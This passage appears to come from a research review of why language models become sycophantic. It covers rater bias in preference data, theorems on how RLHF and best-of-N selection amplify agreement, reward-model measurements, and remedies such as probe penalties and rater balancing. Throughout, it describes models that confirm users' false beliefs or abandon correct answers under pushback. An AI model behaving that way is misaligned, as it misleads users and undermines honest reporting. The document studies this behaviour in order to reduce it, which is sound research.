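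Raters had good reason to dislike some disagreement. When only one response strongly challenged a valid claim, raters rejected that response 74% of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 60% of the time in the other two datasets. A reward model trained on these votes may still learn to penalize disagreement regardless of who is right.

The grading is uncertain. When two other AI models graded many of the same pairs, any two of the three graders agreed 71% to 78% of the time on whether a response showed inappropriate agreement. The original grader found it in 42% of responses, and the lowest rate from any grader was 31%. All three found that preferred responses were more agreeable in all three datasets, so the overall direction seems reliable. Random grading errors would make the measured margins smaller than the true ones. The results for invalid moral claims deserve more caution, because calling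 a moral claim invalid takes judgement and the grader may be biased.

Raters partly reward tone. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in existing preference datasets. The preferred responses offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language, but were no more likely to accept the assumptions in the user's question. A rater can therefore prefer a sympathetic answer without preferring one that endorses a mistake. For 99 of the requests, the preferences came from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated the responses, so this evidence is not purely about people.

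Even if raters' beliefs do bias preference data, that bias may explain only part of why chatbots are sycophantic. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, when the models had learned only from text and example answers, they already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. These results are weaker evidence about human raters than they appear, because the preference labels for at least one of the models, Tülu 3, came largely from GPT-4o. But they do mean that we can't infer a bias among raters from a finished chatbot's behaviour alone.

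### Supporting the user or agreeing with oneself

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) mainly prove theorems about how training can strengthen a tilt in preference data, but they also suggest two reasons why the tilt might exist. A rater may favour a response that supports the user because it feels kind or saves the user's face, even if she knows the user is wrong. She may also show self-agreement, favouring the response that matches her own belief. When she shares the user's misconception, self-agreement leads her to reward the response that confirms it.

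The two causes lead to different choices only when the rater and the user disagree. Suppose a user writes that hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19, and the rater knows from the large trials that it doesn't. She picks the response that agrees with him if she favours support for the user, and the correction if she favours her own belief. If she also believes the drug works, both causes lead her to pick the false response.

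Only self-agreement, where raters prefer responses that match their own beliefs, depends on the rater's prior belief. Even a rater who judges both responses fairly can show it. A preference for responses that support the user would bias the data even if every rater knew the truth.

Existing data rarely show raters and users disagreeing. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers held the conversations themselves and chose between two replies as they went. So the "user" whose beliefs GPT-4 looked for in the regression was the rater, and the regression could not distinguish a preference for responses that match the user's beliefs from a preference for responses that match the rater's.

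### When raters write the prompts

Shapira and colleagues call this arrangement, in which the person who wrote the prompt also chooses between the responses, author-coupled labelling. They argue that if self-agreement is an important cause of the tilt, the tilt should be strongest here, because someone who writes a mistaken prompt usually believes the mistake. They conjecture that author-coupled data produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than data from independent raters do.

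A simple example shows why raters' beliefs might matter. Suppose raters choose the response that matches their own belief 80% of the time, and don't otherwise care about supporting the user. Some users state a false belief in their prompts and others state the true one. The table shows how often raters would choose the response that agrees with the user.

| Who chooses | Prompt states the false belief | Prompt states the true belief |
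|---|---|---|
| The prompt's author | 80% | 80% |
| A stranger, if 30% of people hold the false belief | 38% | 62% |
| A stranger, if 80% of people hold the false belief | 68% | 32% |

When users rate responses to their own prompts, they prefer the response that agrees with them, whether or not they are right. A reward model trained on these choices would learn to agree with whoever is asking, even if the data contained equal numbers of believers and doubters. When strangers rate the responses instead, the user's opinion no longer matters, and the reward model learns to prefer the more popular belief. This is a large improvement if most people are right. But if most people are wrong, strangers still prefer the false response, and the chatbot would also learn to contradict the users who know better.

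Independent labelling would therefore help most with mistakes that few people make. It would do little about a misconception that most raters share.

Author-coupled labelling, in which people rate answers to their own prompts, is common. Visitors to Chatbot Arena type their own questions and then vote on the answers. The crowd workers who produced HH-RLHF also wrote their own messages, though Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as playing the role of a user. Workers paid to keep a conversation going may raise subjects they have no opinion on and write things they don't believe, which would weaken self-agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't make clear who wrote the prompts in Community Alignment. The test on 266 misconceptions used independent raters throughout.

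The two datasets in which raters wrote the prompts have the largest margins in favour of agreement. This fits the conjecture but is a weak test of it, because the datasets also differ in their subjects, the models that wrote the responses, the instructions to raters and the raters' countries. If the annotators in Community Alignment also wrote their own prompts, the comparison has no bearing on the conjecture.

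In the Chatbot Arena data, the grader had also noted how open each user seemed to disagreement. When users made claims that nobody could verify, the margin in favour of agreement was 17.2 points for the least open users and 5.3 for the most open. When the most open users made an invalid claim, they slightly preferred the response that agreed less (−3.5). These users cast the votes themselves, so their attitude to contradiction seems to have affected the data. But being open to contradiction is different from doubting one's belief, and a model may give a worse answer when it disagrees with a hostile message.

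Nobody seems to have tested directly whether raters' beliefs push preference data towards confirming falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, and in their experiments they score responses with existing reward models instead of collecting new choices from people. A test would need the person who wrote each prompt and a stranger to choose between the same two responses.

### How people rate a chatbot that agrees with them

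In several experiments, people rated a chatbot after it agreed or disagreed with them. In most of these experiments the raters were also the users, much as in author-coupled labelling, but the experimenters controlled whether the AI agreed.

In 2025, Steve Rathje and colleagues reported three experiments in which 3,285 people talked with chatbots about political topics. Participants saw the chatbots that agreed with them as unbiased and those that challenged them as highly biased. Conversations with the agreeing chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. If raters see agreement as neutrality, telling them to penalise biased answers could lead them to penalise corrections.

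Part of that judgement may be reasonable, according to Hahn and Harris's argument about unwelcome sources. But the chatbots were designed to take sides, so those that agreed were no more neutral than those that disagreed.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied personal conflicts. In one experiment, 804 people imagined they had written a Reddit post whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that sided with either the writer or the readers. In another experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI over eight rounds.

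| Increase when the AI took the person's side | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | 9% | 9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | 6% | 8% |
| Trust in its morals | 6% | 9% |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% | 13% |

In both experiments, people the AI sided with also became surer that they had been right, and less willing to apologise or make amends. Some called the agreeing AI "objective" or "fair", but unlike in the political experiments, people who had spoken to the disagreeing AI mentioned objectivity about as often.

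In the live conversations, the AI that disagreed was instructed to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever had happened, so it was a poor example of honest advice. Many people would rate its responses lower for being harsh or wrong. The imagined conflicts make a fairer comparison, because there the disagreeing response reflected the verdict of other readers.

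Ratings of quality and willingness to return rose by the same percentages for people's own conflicts as for imagined ones, while trust in the AI rose slightly more for their own. If a personal stake made people reward agreement more, the effects should have been larger for their own conflicts. The two experiments differed in too many other ways for this to count against the author-coupling conjecture, but it suggests that people who only imagine being in a conflict, as a paid rater might, can show much of the same preference for agreement.

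In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement, one to be mildly sycophantic, and one to be strongly sycophantic. The fourth had no special instructions.

In separate tests, a simulated user repeatedly challenged each version's answers to factual questions. The accurate version ended up right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. But people found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and trusted it less than the ordinary one. The sycophantic versions were rated no better than the ordinary one, which was already fairly agreeable. People seem to have penalised pushback but not rewarded heavy flattery any more than ordinary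 agreeableness.

The policy questions had no right answer, so these people were not rewarding falsehoods. They also rated their own conversations, so the experiment can't show whether they disliked having their own opinion challenged or would have disliked the same manner towards anyone.

People may also learn from a chatbot they rate poorly. In an experiment with 83 participants, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* that people trusted a chatbot less when it consistently opposed them, but were more likely to change their opinion in a later discussion.

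In all of these experiments, people rated one AI after either a conversation or a single response, whereas preference data come from raters comparing responses. A rater might penalise a correction less if the alternative is obvious flattery, or more if the alternative is a well-argued defence of her own view.

### Beliefs, truth and choices in the same data

To measure self-agreement, researchers need to know what each rater believed beforehand, what was true, and which response she chose. Preference datasets seldom include raters' prior beliefs. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026), they typically contain the prompt, the responses and the choice, often with a timestamp and sometimes with a code that identifies the rater.

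Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on stress, which they suspect may change what raters prefer, though they have not yet tested this. Their argument that adding raters won't average out a shared leaning applies equally to beliefs. They also cite work by Maarten Sap and colleagues, who found that people's beliefs and identities influence which messages they label as toxic. Labelling toxic language is a different task from comparing answers, but both are paid annotation.

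PRISM, the dataset that supplied most of the requests in *ELEPHANT*, comes closer than most to recording what raters believe. Its participants answered a survey about their backgrounds and general values before they rated chatbots, but those answers don't establish whether a rater believes a particular claim. The table compares what other sources recorded.

| Source | Rater's own belief | Truth of the claim | What the rater did |
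|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment | Not recorded | Judged later by an AI | Chose between responses |
| Sharma and colleagues, 266 misconceptions | Not recorded | Known | Chose between responses |
| Naveed and Fain | Recorded beforehand | No right answer | Rated one chatbot |
| Rahman and colleagues, debates | Recorded beforehand | Known | Chose between two sides |

Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 debates have all three parts, although the researchers weren't collecting preference data. Judges sided with the false argument in 91 of 165 debates (55%) when they had started with the wrong answer, compared with 43 of 283 (15%) when they had started with the correct one.

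If a developer had used these verdicts as labels, 134 of the 448 would have favoured the falsehood. In 91 of these, or about two thirds, the label would have confirmed a mistake the judge had made before hearing any argument. The other third would have come from judges who were right before the debate.

That gap of 40 points is the closest thing to a direct measurement of self-agreement, but it probably overstates the effect of belief alone. Judges who started with the right answer may have known more about the claim, and the researchers had chosen the judges for their thoughtfulness in earlier sessions. The judges also decided whether a claim was true, while a rater decides which response is better and may reward clarity, sources or tone. On the other hand, each judge spent several minutes questioning both sides, more attention than most paid raters can give to a pair of responses.

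## How does a small bias among raters become a habit of the trained model?

Training on raters' choices can turn a modest majority for a false answer into a large one. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens, and their mathematics is the same whether raters favour the false answer because they believe it or because they want to support the user.

### From choices to scores

Suppose a user states a false belief in a prompt *x*, such as that muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising. Let A(x, y) be 1 if the response *y* agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them, and let r(x, y) be the reward model's score.

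The formula that turns a gap between two scores into a chance of being preferred, called the Bradley-Terry model, also works in reverse. If raters prefer an agreeing response y₁ to a correcting response y₀ with probability P, the scores that fit their choices satisfy

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) = ln(P / (1 − P))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose raters who share the user's misconception choose the agreeing response 90% of the time, and other raters choose it 20% of the time. If a share *s* of raters hold the misconception, the agreeing response wins a share P = 0.9s + 0.2(1 − s) of comparisons, which passes 50% once *s* reaches about 43%. The agreeing response can win most comparisons even when most raters don't hold the misconception, because in this example those who do hold it vote more consistently than the rest. If 57% of raters hold the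 misconception, the agreeing response wins 60% of comparisons, and its score is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, higher than the other response's.

A real prompt has many possible responses of each kind. Comparing two agreeing responses shows which is the better of the two, but it can't raise agreeing responses as a group above correcting ones. The same goes for comparing two corrections. Only mixed pairs, with one response of each kind, can do that. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure raters' bias on a prompt with the mixed-pair bias statistic:

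B(x) = average of ln(P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / P(y₀ preferred to y₁))

The average covers pairs of responses that the model gives before preference training, where y₁ agrees and y₀ corrects. If some set of scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, B(x) equals the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting, so a positive B(x) means that the reward model scores agreeing responses higher on average for that prompt.

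Scores can't always reproduce people's choices, because people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Shapira and colleagues proved that the reward gap is still at least

B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted probabilities for mixed pairs, and δ is a number such that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. In the illustration, B(x) is 0.41, so if the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90%, an average error of less than about 3.6 percentage points can't reverse the sign.

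### From scores to answers

The penalty that keeps the chatbot near its starting point, called the base model here, is the second term in what training tries to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the chatbot's probabilities for its answers have moved from the base model's. The number β is the optimisation strength. A larger β makes moving away cheaper, so the scores matter more. If training finds the exact optimum, the chatbot's probability of giving response *y* is

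π_β(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z

where π_base(y | x) is the base model's probability of giving it, and Z is the base model's average value of e^(βr), which makes the new probabilities add up to 1. From this, Shapira and colleagues derive their main result:

change in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov is the covariance across the base model's own responses to the prompt. It is positive if the responses that agree also tend to have high values of e^(βr). Because every response either agrees or corrects, the formula can also be written as

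change in the agreement rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the base model's probability of agreeing, and m₁ and m₀ are the average values of e^(βr) among its agreeing and correcting responses. Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose the base model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, every response that corrects the belief scores 0, and every response that agrees with it scores ln 1.5. At β = 1, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15, so agreement rises by 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 / 1.15, or 9 percentage points, to 39%. Each further unit of β multiplies the odds of agreeing by 1.5, so at β = 5 the chatbot agrees 76% of the time. The table repeats the calculation for other shares of raters.

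| Raters who hold the misconception | Agreeing response wins | Its lead in reward | Chatbot agrees at β = 1 | Chatbot agrees at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 41% | −0.36 | 23% | 6% |
| 43% | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 57% | 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 76% |
| 71% | 70% | +0.85 | 50% | 97% |

Strong optimisation amplifies whichever response gets most of the votes. When 30% of raters hold the misconception, 41% of the votes go to the falsehood, but training nearly eliminates it from the chatbot's answers. When 57% hold the misconception, the same procedure makes the falsehood the chatbot's usual answer. Better optimisation therefore can't be relied on to remove raters' errors, although it does so wherever most of the votes are right.

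Developers can also use a reward model without further training, by generating N responses and returning the one with the highest score. This is best-of-N selection, and the result for it has a similar form:

change in the agreement rate = N × Cov(A, U^(N−1))

U is a response's rank, measured as the share of the base model's responses that score no higher than it does. Only the order of the scores matters, so a tiny lead in reward has the same effect as a large one. If every agreeing response outranks every correcting one, the user gets a correction only when all N responses are corrections. With a base model that agrees 30% of the time, the user then gets an agreeing response 51% of the time when N is 2, 76% when N is 4 and 99% when N is 13. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, which makes the effect smaller.

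### How often real reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap using test prompts that Sharma and colleagues had built from factual quizzes. In some prompts, the user suggests an answer but is "really not sure". In others, the user objects to an answer the AI has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all the responses.

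On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average score than the corrections. The share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. Corrections scored higher on the other prompts, so in most cases these reward models would push a chatbot towards the truth.

The measurement has some problems. The instructions for agreeing responses ruled out any admission that the user might be wrong, so those responses may have sounded more confident. The researchers didn't control for tone or length. Some prompts were poor tests of sycophancy, such as one in which the user asks for the AI's favourite colour and guesses blue. One published template has the user guess correctly, and if prompts from that template counted towards the total, some of the rewarded agreement was correct.

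More importantly for the effect of prior beliefs, the prompts state a user's belief, but nobody recorded what the raters behind the three reward models believed. The 30 to 40% therefore measures how often reward models favour agreement with the user, whatever the reason.

The researchers then tested whether the gap predicts how selection affects sycophancy. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N to responses from a different chatbot. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreement had the higher average reward and fell on the others. The method partly guarantees this result, because the same reward model measured the gap and selected the responses. But the result shows that a gap measured on responses written on request carries over to another model's ordinary responses.

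They also report that a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its starting version. This increase is harder to reconcile with reward models that favoured correction on most prompts, though the chatbot may have been trained with a different reward model.

Sharma and colleagues also found effects in both directions. When they applied best-of-N with the reward model behind Claude 2, the selected responses less often adopted users' wrong answers or repeated their mistakes, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which used the same reward model, the model repeated users' mistakes more often. This is consistent with the theory, since the covariance depends on which responses the starting model gives and on how strong the optimisation is, but Sharma and colleagues did not identify the cause.

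They found clearer harm in a harder test. They told a chatbot to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 responses to each misconception, and had the reward model choose one. For the hardest misconceptions, the chosen response was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect judge of truth would have cut that to about 25%, so the reward model often passed over an available truthful response.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked this process during training, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make the judge favour agreement. For each value, they trained one version of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a judge that rewarded the value and another with a judge that rewarded its opposite. Then they measured how often each version failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting.

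| Training steps | Extra inappropriate agreement when the judge rewarded the value |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 points |
| 250 | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 3.0 points |

By the end, all 20 differences were positive. The test prompts were new to the models, so the models had learned something more general than how to answer particular questions. But the final rates were 39.9% and 36.9%, a far smaller change than the one in the illustration. The researchers had also chosen the values to produce an effect. When they picked 20 values at random, some differences were positive and others negative.

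### Where the theory may not hold

The theorems assume unlimited comparisons and a training process that reaches the exact optimum. They also treat each prompt separately, with raters' choices setting the scores for that prompt. Raters see only a tiny fraction of the prompts that users will write, so a habit has to spread to prompts that nobody rated, and the theorems don't explain how that happens.

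In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that sycophancy can spread from data with no visible sycophancy. They measured how often OLMo-3-7B, an open model, dropped a correct answer after a user objected. The rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. Only 11 of the training examples, or 0.004%, involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model giving in to a false correction.

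The cause seems to have been which model wrote each response. In nearly half of the pairs, the preferred response came from a large model, Qwen3-32B, and the rejected one from a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B. The large model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses reduced it to 0.6%. No rater's beliefs affected the labels on those pairs, so a chatbot can become sycophantic without the bias that Shapira and colleagues describe.

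When raters have rare but strong preferences, a chatbot can also learn to agree less even though agreeing responses win more often than corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing responses beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so badly written that they win only 2% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of their comparisons with corrections, but their average reward is slightly lower. Very weak optimisation would therefore reduce agreement a little. With stronger optimisation, at β = 1, the chatbot drops the badly written responses and keeps the rest, and agreement rises from 30% to 37%. The gap in average reward reliably predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimisation is weak.

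The reversal can also happen in the other direction. Suppose every agreeing response scores 1, while one correction in 20 is excellent and scores 3, and the rest score 0. With the same base model, agreement rises to 37% at β = 1 and then falls to 13% at β = 2, because stronger optimisation favours the excellent corrections. A few very good corrections among the model's possible responses could do more to prevent sycophancy than many mediocre ones, if raters recognise them.

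Because of the factor p(1 − p), a base model that almost never agrees with a false belief has little agreement to amplify. This protection weakens as β grows. With a lead of ln 1.5, a model that agrees 1% of the time rises to 1.5% at β = 1, 7% at β = 5 and 97% at β = 20.

The relevant probability is also the chance that the model agrees after the user has stated a belief, which may be much higher than the chance that it makes the same mistake unprompted. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured the difference in 13 versions of open models by recording how large a lead the model's own answer had before the user said anything and how much the user's claim reduced it. Even models trained only on text prediction moved towards a claim in the prompt, and moved further when the claim came from a professor than when it came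 from an unreliable stranger.

Later training made the models favor their answers by much larger margins, which protected those answers when the claim came with the question, but much less in conversation. When a user replied to a correct answer by suggesting a wrong one, the fully or partly trained models switched on 61 to 100% of questions, and every trained version of OLMo-2 switched even on the questions it had been most confident about. Models trained only on example answers changed their answers more often than their base versions when asked only "Are you sure?", and preference training then made one family, Tülu 3, do so less often.

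### A penalty for agreement

If the reward favours agreement with false beliefs, a developer can subtract something from it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that stops preference training from making the chatbot more sycophantic than its base model. On prompts with a false belief, the new reward is

r(x, y) − λA(x, y), with λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀))

The penalty λ is just large enough to cancel any increase in agreement that training would cause, and it is zero when there would be no increase. The researchers proved that no other way of meeting this limit changes the trained chatbot less, as measured by KL divergence. In the illustration, λ is ln 1.5, which cancels the agreeing response's lead and leaves the chatbot agreeing 30% of the time. This is the base model's error rate, so the penalty prevents amplification but does not correct the base model's existing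 errors. A separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, but the researchers also describe a single penalty that limits the average agreement rate across all prompts with false beliefs.

In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) tested a penalty for sycophantic responses. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to recognise sycophancy, and subtracted its score from the reward. They then measured whether a chatbot praised poems more when the user liked them. Choosing the response that a reward model called UltraRM scored highest, out of up to 32, made the chatbot more sycophantic. With the penalty, it became less sycophantic. Another reward model, Starling-RM, reduced sycophancy even without the penalty, and the penalty reduced it further.

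A penalty like this depends on detecting agreement reliably. Suppose the detector in the illustration misses one agreeing response in five. The missed responses keep their full lead, so at β = 5 training shifts towards them and the chatbot agrees 50% of the time instead of 30%. Raising the penalty would help, but even an unlimited penalty would leave agreement at 39%, all of it in forms the detector misses. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a paper on rewards built from explicit criteria, similarly notes that a large penalty can still favour the more sycophantic response if the grader gives it a lower sycophancy score.

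Agreement is hard to detect because a response can endorse a belief by leaving things out. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found sycophancy in five reward models, including some of the best available. Removing a single direction from a reward model's internal activity reduced simpler biases, such as a preference for long answers, but did not work well on sycophancy. Papadatos and Freedman got better results, but with older reward models and mostly on opinions about poems, and they warn that probes can be brittle.

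The penalty should apply only to agreement with false beliefs, so it also requires a way to tell which users are wrong. When Papadatos and Freedman trained their probe only on questions of opinion, it learned to penalise all agreement, which would include agreeing that the earth is round. They fixed this by adding film reviews that were clearly positive or negative and labelling agreement as sycophantic only when the user had misread the review.

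The penalty works when the developer knows the right answer. But if most raters share a misconception, the people labelling users' beliefs as true or false may well share it too. They would then label the false belief as true, and the penalty would never apply to it.

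## What reduces the effect?

A penalty for agreement changes the reward after raters have made their choices. Other remedies act earlier, by changing how people judge or how developers collect their judgements. Some developers replace the human rater with a model. Hardly anyone has tested these remedies on people judging an AI's reasoning, so much of the support for them comes from older psychology research and from arithmetic.

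### Changing how people judge

Asking people to be fair does little, perhaps because they think they already are. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) found in *Considering the opposite* that getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This held both when people assessed new evidence on social issues and when they tested their impressions of someone's personality. For example, a believer in hydroxychloroquine could ask herself whether several hundred recoveries would convince her that a drug she distrusted worked.

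The method also works on some experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer reported in 2000 that experts who listed arguments against a suggested value were less swayed by it. But the method requires good objections, and people may not think of any on a question they know little about. Recchia and colleagues gave their freelancers AI-written questions to research, but these mainly made the freelancers more doubtful of the AI's correct answers.

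*Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether working with an AI, or getting guidance on prompting it, would reduce confirmation bias. In the preliminary findings, neither made a significant difference, and people's overall beliefs remained strongly biased. The AI identified credible information better than the groups of people did, so participants had a useful source but did not benefit much from it. These findings don't rule out a modest benefit. Guidance on what to ask an AI also may not improve how people judge its replies.

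*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context in which warning people that the AI could be biased or wrong made them less likely to adopt its biases. This is consistent with the null result, because a warning lowers trust in the source. Suppose people accept 80% of the bad rationales that match their beliefs and 50% of those that don't, and a warning lowers both figures by 15 percentage points. People then accept fewer bad rationales, but the effect of prior belief is still 30 points.

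Another approach is to hide the conclusion until the evaluator has judged the reasoning. With the names removed, the argument for hydroxychloroquine becomes "doctors gave a treatment to several hundred patients, and most of them recovered, so it works", and someone who believes in the drug has no reason to defend the argument. Recchia and colleagues describe a similar ideal for debate, in which the judge has no prior leaning and doesn't know which side the model favours. In practice, evaluators can usually guess the conclusion from the reasons. Removing the names can also hide information the evaluator needs to find the flaw. Most hospital patients with COVID-19 recovered without the drug, but the evaluator can only use that fact if they know which disease the patients had.

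Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's answer gives the evaluator a view to compare with it, but may also entrench that view. In Kokje's face-matching experiments, people who saw the advice later over-relied on it less but ignored more of its correct advice. *Judge first, then ask*, an online article about a reanalysis of earlier data, reports the opposite pattern. People who judged first accepted more of the AI's right answers but rejected fewer of its wrong ones. They did better overall because the AI was right about three quarters of the time, so judging first could do harm with a less accurate AI. The article is a secondhand account and deserves less weight than Kokje's experiments.

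Neither result concerns the errors that evaluators miss because the AI's answer matches what they already believed. If the AI repeats a mistake the evaluator has already written down, her written judgement only makes the mistake look confirmed. But a written first judgement lets an employer find the cases where the evaluator and the AI agreed, and send some of them to a second reader who has seen neither answer.

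Money and time haven't helped much by themselves. A bonus made no meaningful difference when people checked emissions figures, and the freelancers became more confident in wrong answers during 20 minutes of research. Both encourage people to work harder, but not necessarily on the answers they already agree with. Paying evaluators for each flaw they find in an answer they agree with would direct that effort better, although it might also encourage them to invent flaws.

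### Changing how developers collect labels

Researchers usually protect against unreliable raters by asking several and taking the majority view. Suppose each rater judges 70% of comparisons correctly. If their errors are independent and all comparisons are equally hard, the majority view is right 84% of the time with five raters and 98% with 25.

Now suppose a common misconception affects one comparison in five. Each rater is right 30% of the time on those comparisons and 80% of the time on the rest, so their average accuracy is still 70%.

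| Raters per comparison | No shared misconception | Ordinary comparisons | Comparisons affected by the misconception | Both kinds together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| 5 | 84% | 94% | 16% | 79% |
| 25 | 98% | over 99% | 2% | 80% |

Adding raters removes nearly all the scattered errors, but it lowers the chance of catching the misconception from 30% to 2%. The developer would see the raters agreeing and might take that as a sign of quality. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality control based on agreement doesn't remove a bias that raters share. It could even make the data worse, because a developer who drops raters for disagreeing with their colleagues would drop the ones who recognize the misconception.

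When strangers judge the responses instead of the person who wrote the prompt, a response no longer gains an advantage by agreeing with that person. But strangers still tend to favor responses that repeat a misconception many of them share, and the instructions they receive can bring back part of the problem. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, the HH-RLHF project asked crowd workers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. A stranger who follows that instruction may judge much as the user would, just as people who only imagined being in a personal conflict judged much like people who were in one.

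A developer could also recruit equal numbers of raters who hold a belief and raters who reject it. Suppose raters compare a response that repeats a misconception with a better-argued response that corrects it, and 70% of the usual raters hold the misconception. Believers choose the false response 70% of the time and the others choose it 10% of the time. The false response then gets 52% of the votes from the usual raters but only 40% from a balanced panel, where the better-argued response wins.

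Balancing does harm when most people are right. If only 5% of the usual raters held the misconception, the false response would get 13% of their votes, and a balanced panel would raise that to 40%. The developer therefore has to know which misconceptions are widespread before deciding where to balance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues instead suggest representative pools of annotators, which would avoid giving half the panel to people with a fringe view, but these annotators would hold misconceptions as often as the public does.

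If the developer records what each rater believes, it can make the correction afterwards. One way is to add a term to the usual formula for raters' choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B + b × m)))

Here *m* is 1 if response A matches the rater's own belief, −1 if response B does, and 0 if neither does, and *b* measures how strongly raters favour their own beliefs. The developer estimates *b* along with the scores, then trains the chatbot on the scores alone. In the example, the believers' 70% and the other raters' 10% give a *b* of about 1.5 and a score for the correction that is 0.67 higher, so raters with no belief either way would prefer it 66% of the time. The result doesn't depend on how many raters are in each group, so the developer doesn't need a balanced panel.

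However, the adjustment can't distinguish prejudice from knowledge. If some raters reject the false response because they have read the trials, the formula discounts their judgement as much as it discounts the believers' judgement. If every rater holds the same belief, the developer can't estimate *b* from that comparison and has to assume *b* is the same as on other questions. Asking raters for their beliefs beforehand may also strengthen the bias by bringing those beliefs to mind. The method is hypothetical for now because preference datasets seldom record what raters believe.

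Auditing is more practical, because a developer can do it with existing data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend sorting comparisons by whether the user's claim is true, then reweighting them so that the data don't reward agreement when the user needs correcting. Their automatic grader matched the majority human label on 275 of 299 examples, but three of the researchers had supplied those labels and discussed the conflicting cases first. They did not train a model on reweighted data, so the study doesn't show how much the audit would help.

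The same audit rule may not suit every dataset. When the stakes of the user's claim went from low to high, the margin in favour of the more agreeable response rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. An auditor who shares the raters' misconception will also label that misconception true, a problem that the agreement penalty has too.

### Replacing people with models

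Replacing human evaluators with models may not remove the effect, because models learn from text written by people and can also confuse a believable conclusion with a valid argument. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. Twelve did better when logic and belief favoured the same answer than when they conflicted. The average gap across all 14 was 10.8 percentage points. It was under two points for the four most accurate models, which included Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 46.9 points for the small Llama 3.2 3B.

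Much of the spread among the weaker models is probably response bias. The researchers counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable, so 64 of the 82 problems where logic and belief agreed were invalid, and 58 of the 78 where they conflicted were valid. A model that called every argument invalid would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a 52-point gap unrelated to belief. Llama 3.2 3B came close to this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments. Two models had gaps in the other direction, and both were more likely to accept an invalid argument than to reject a valid one. The near-zero gaps of the best models are more trustworthy because those models made hardly any mistakes.

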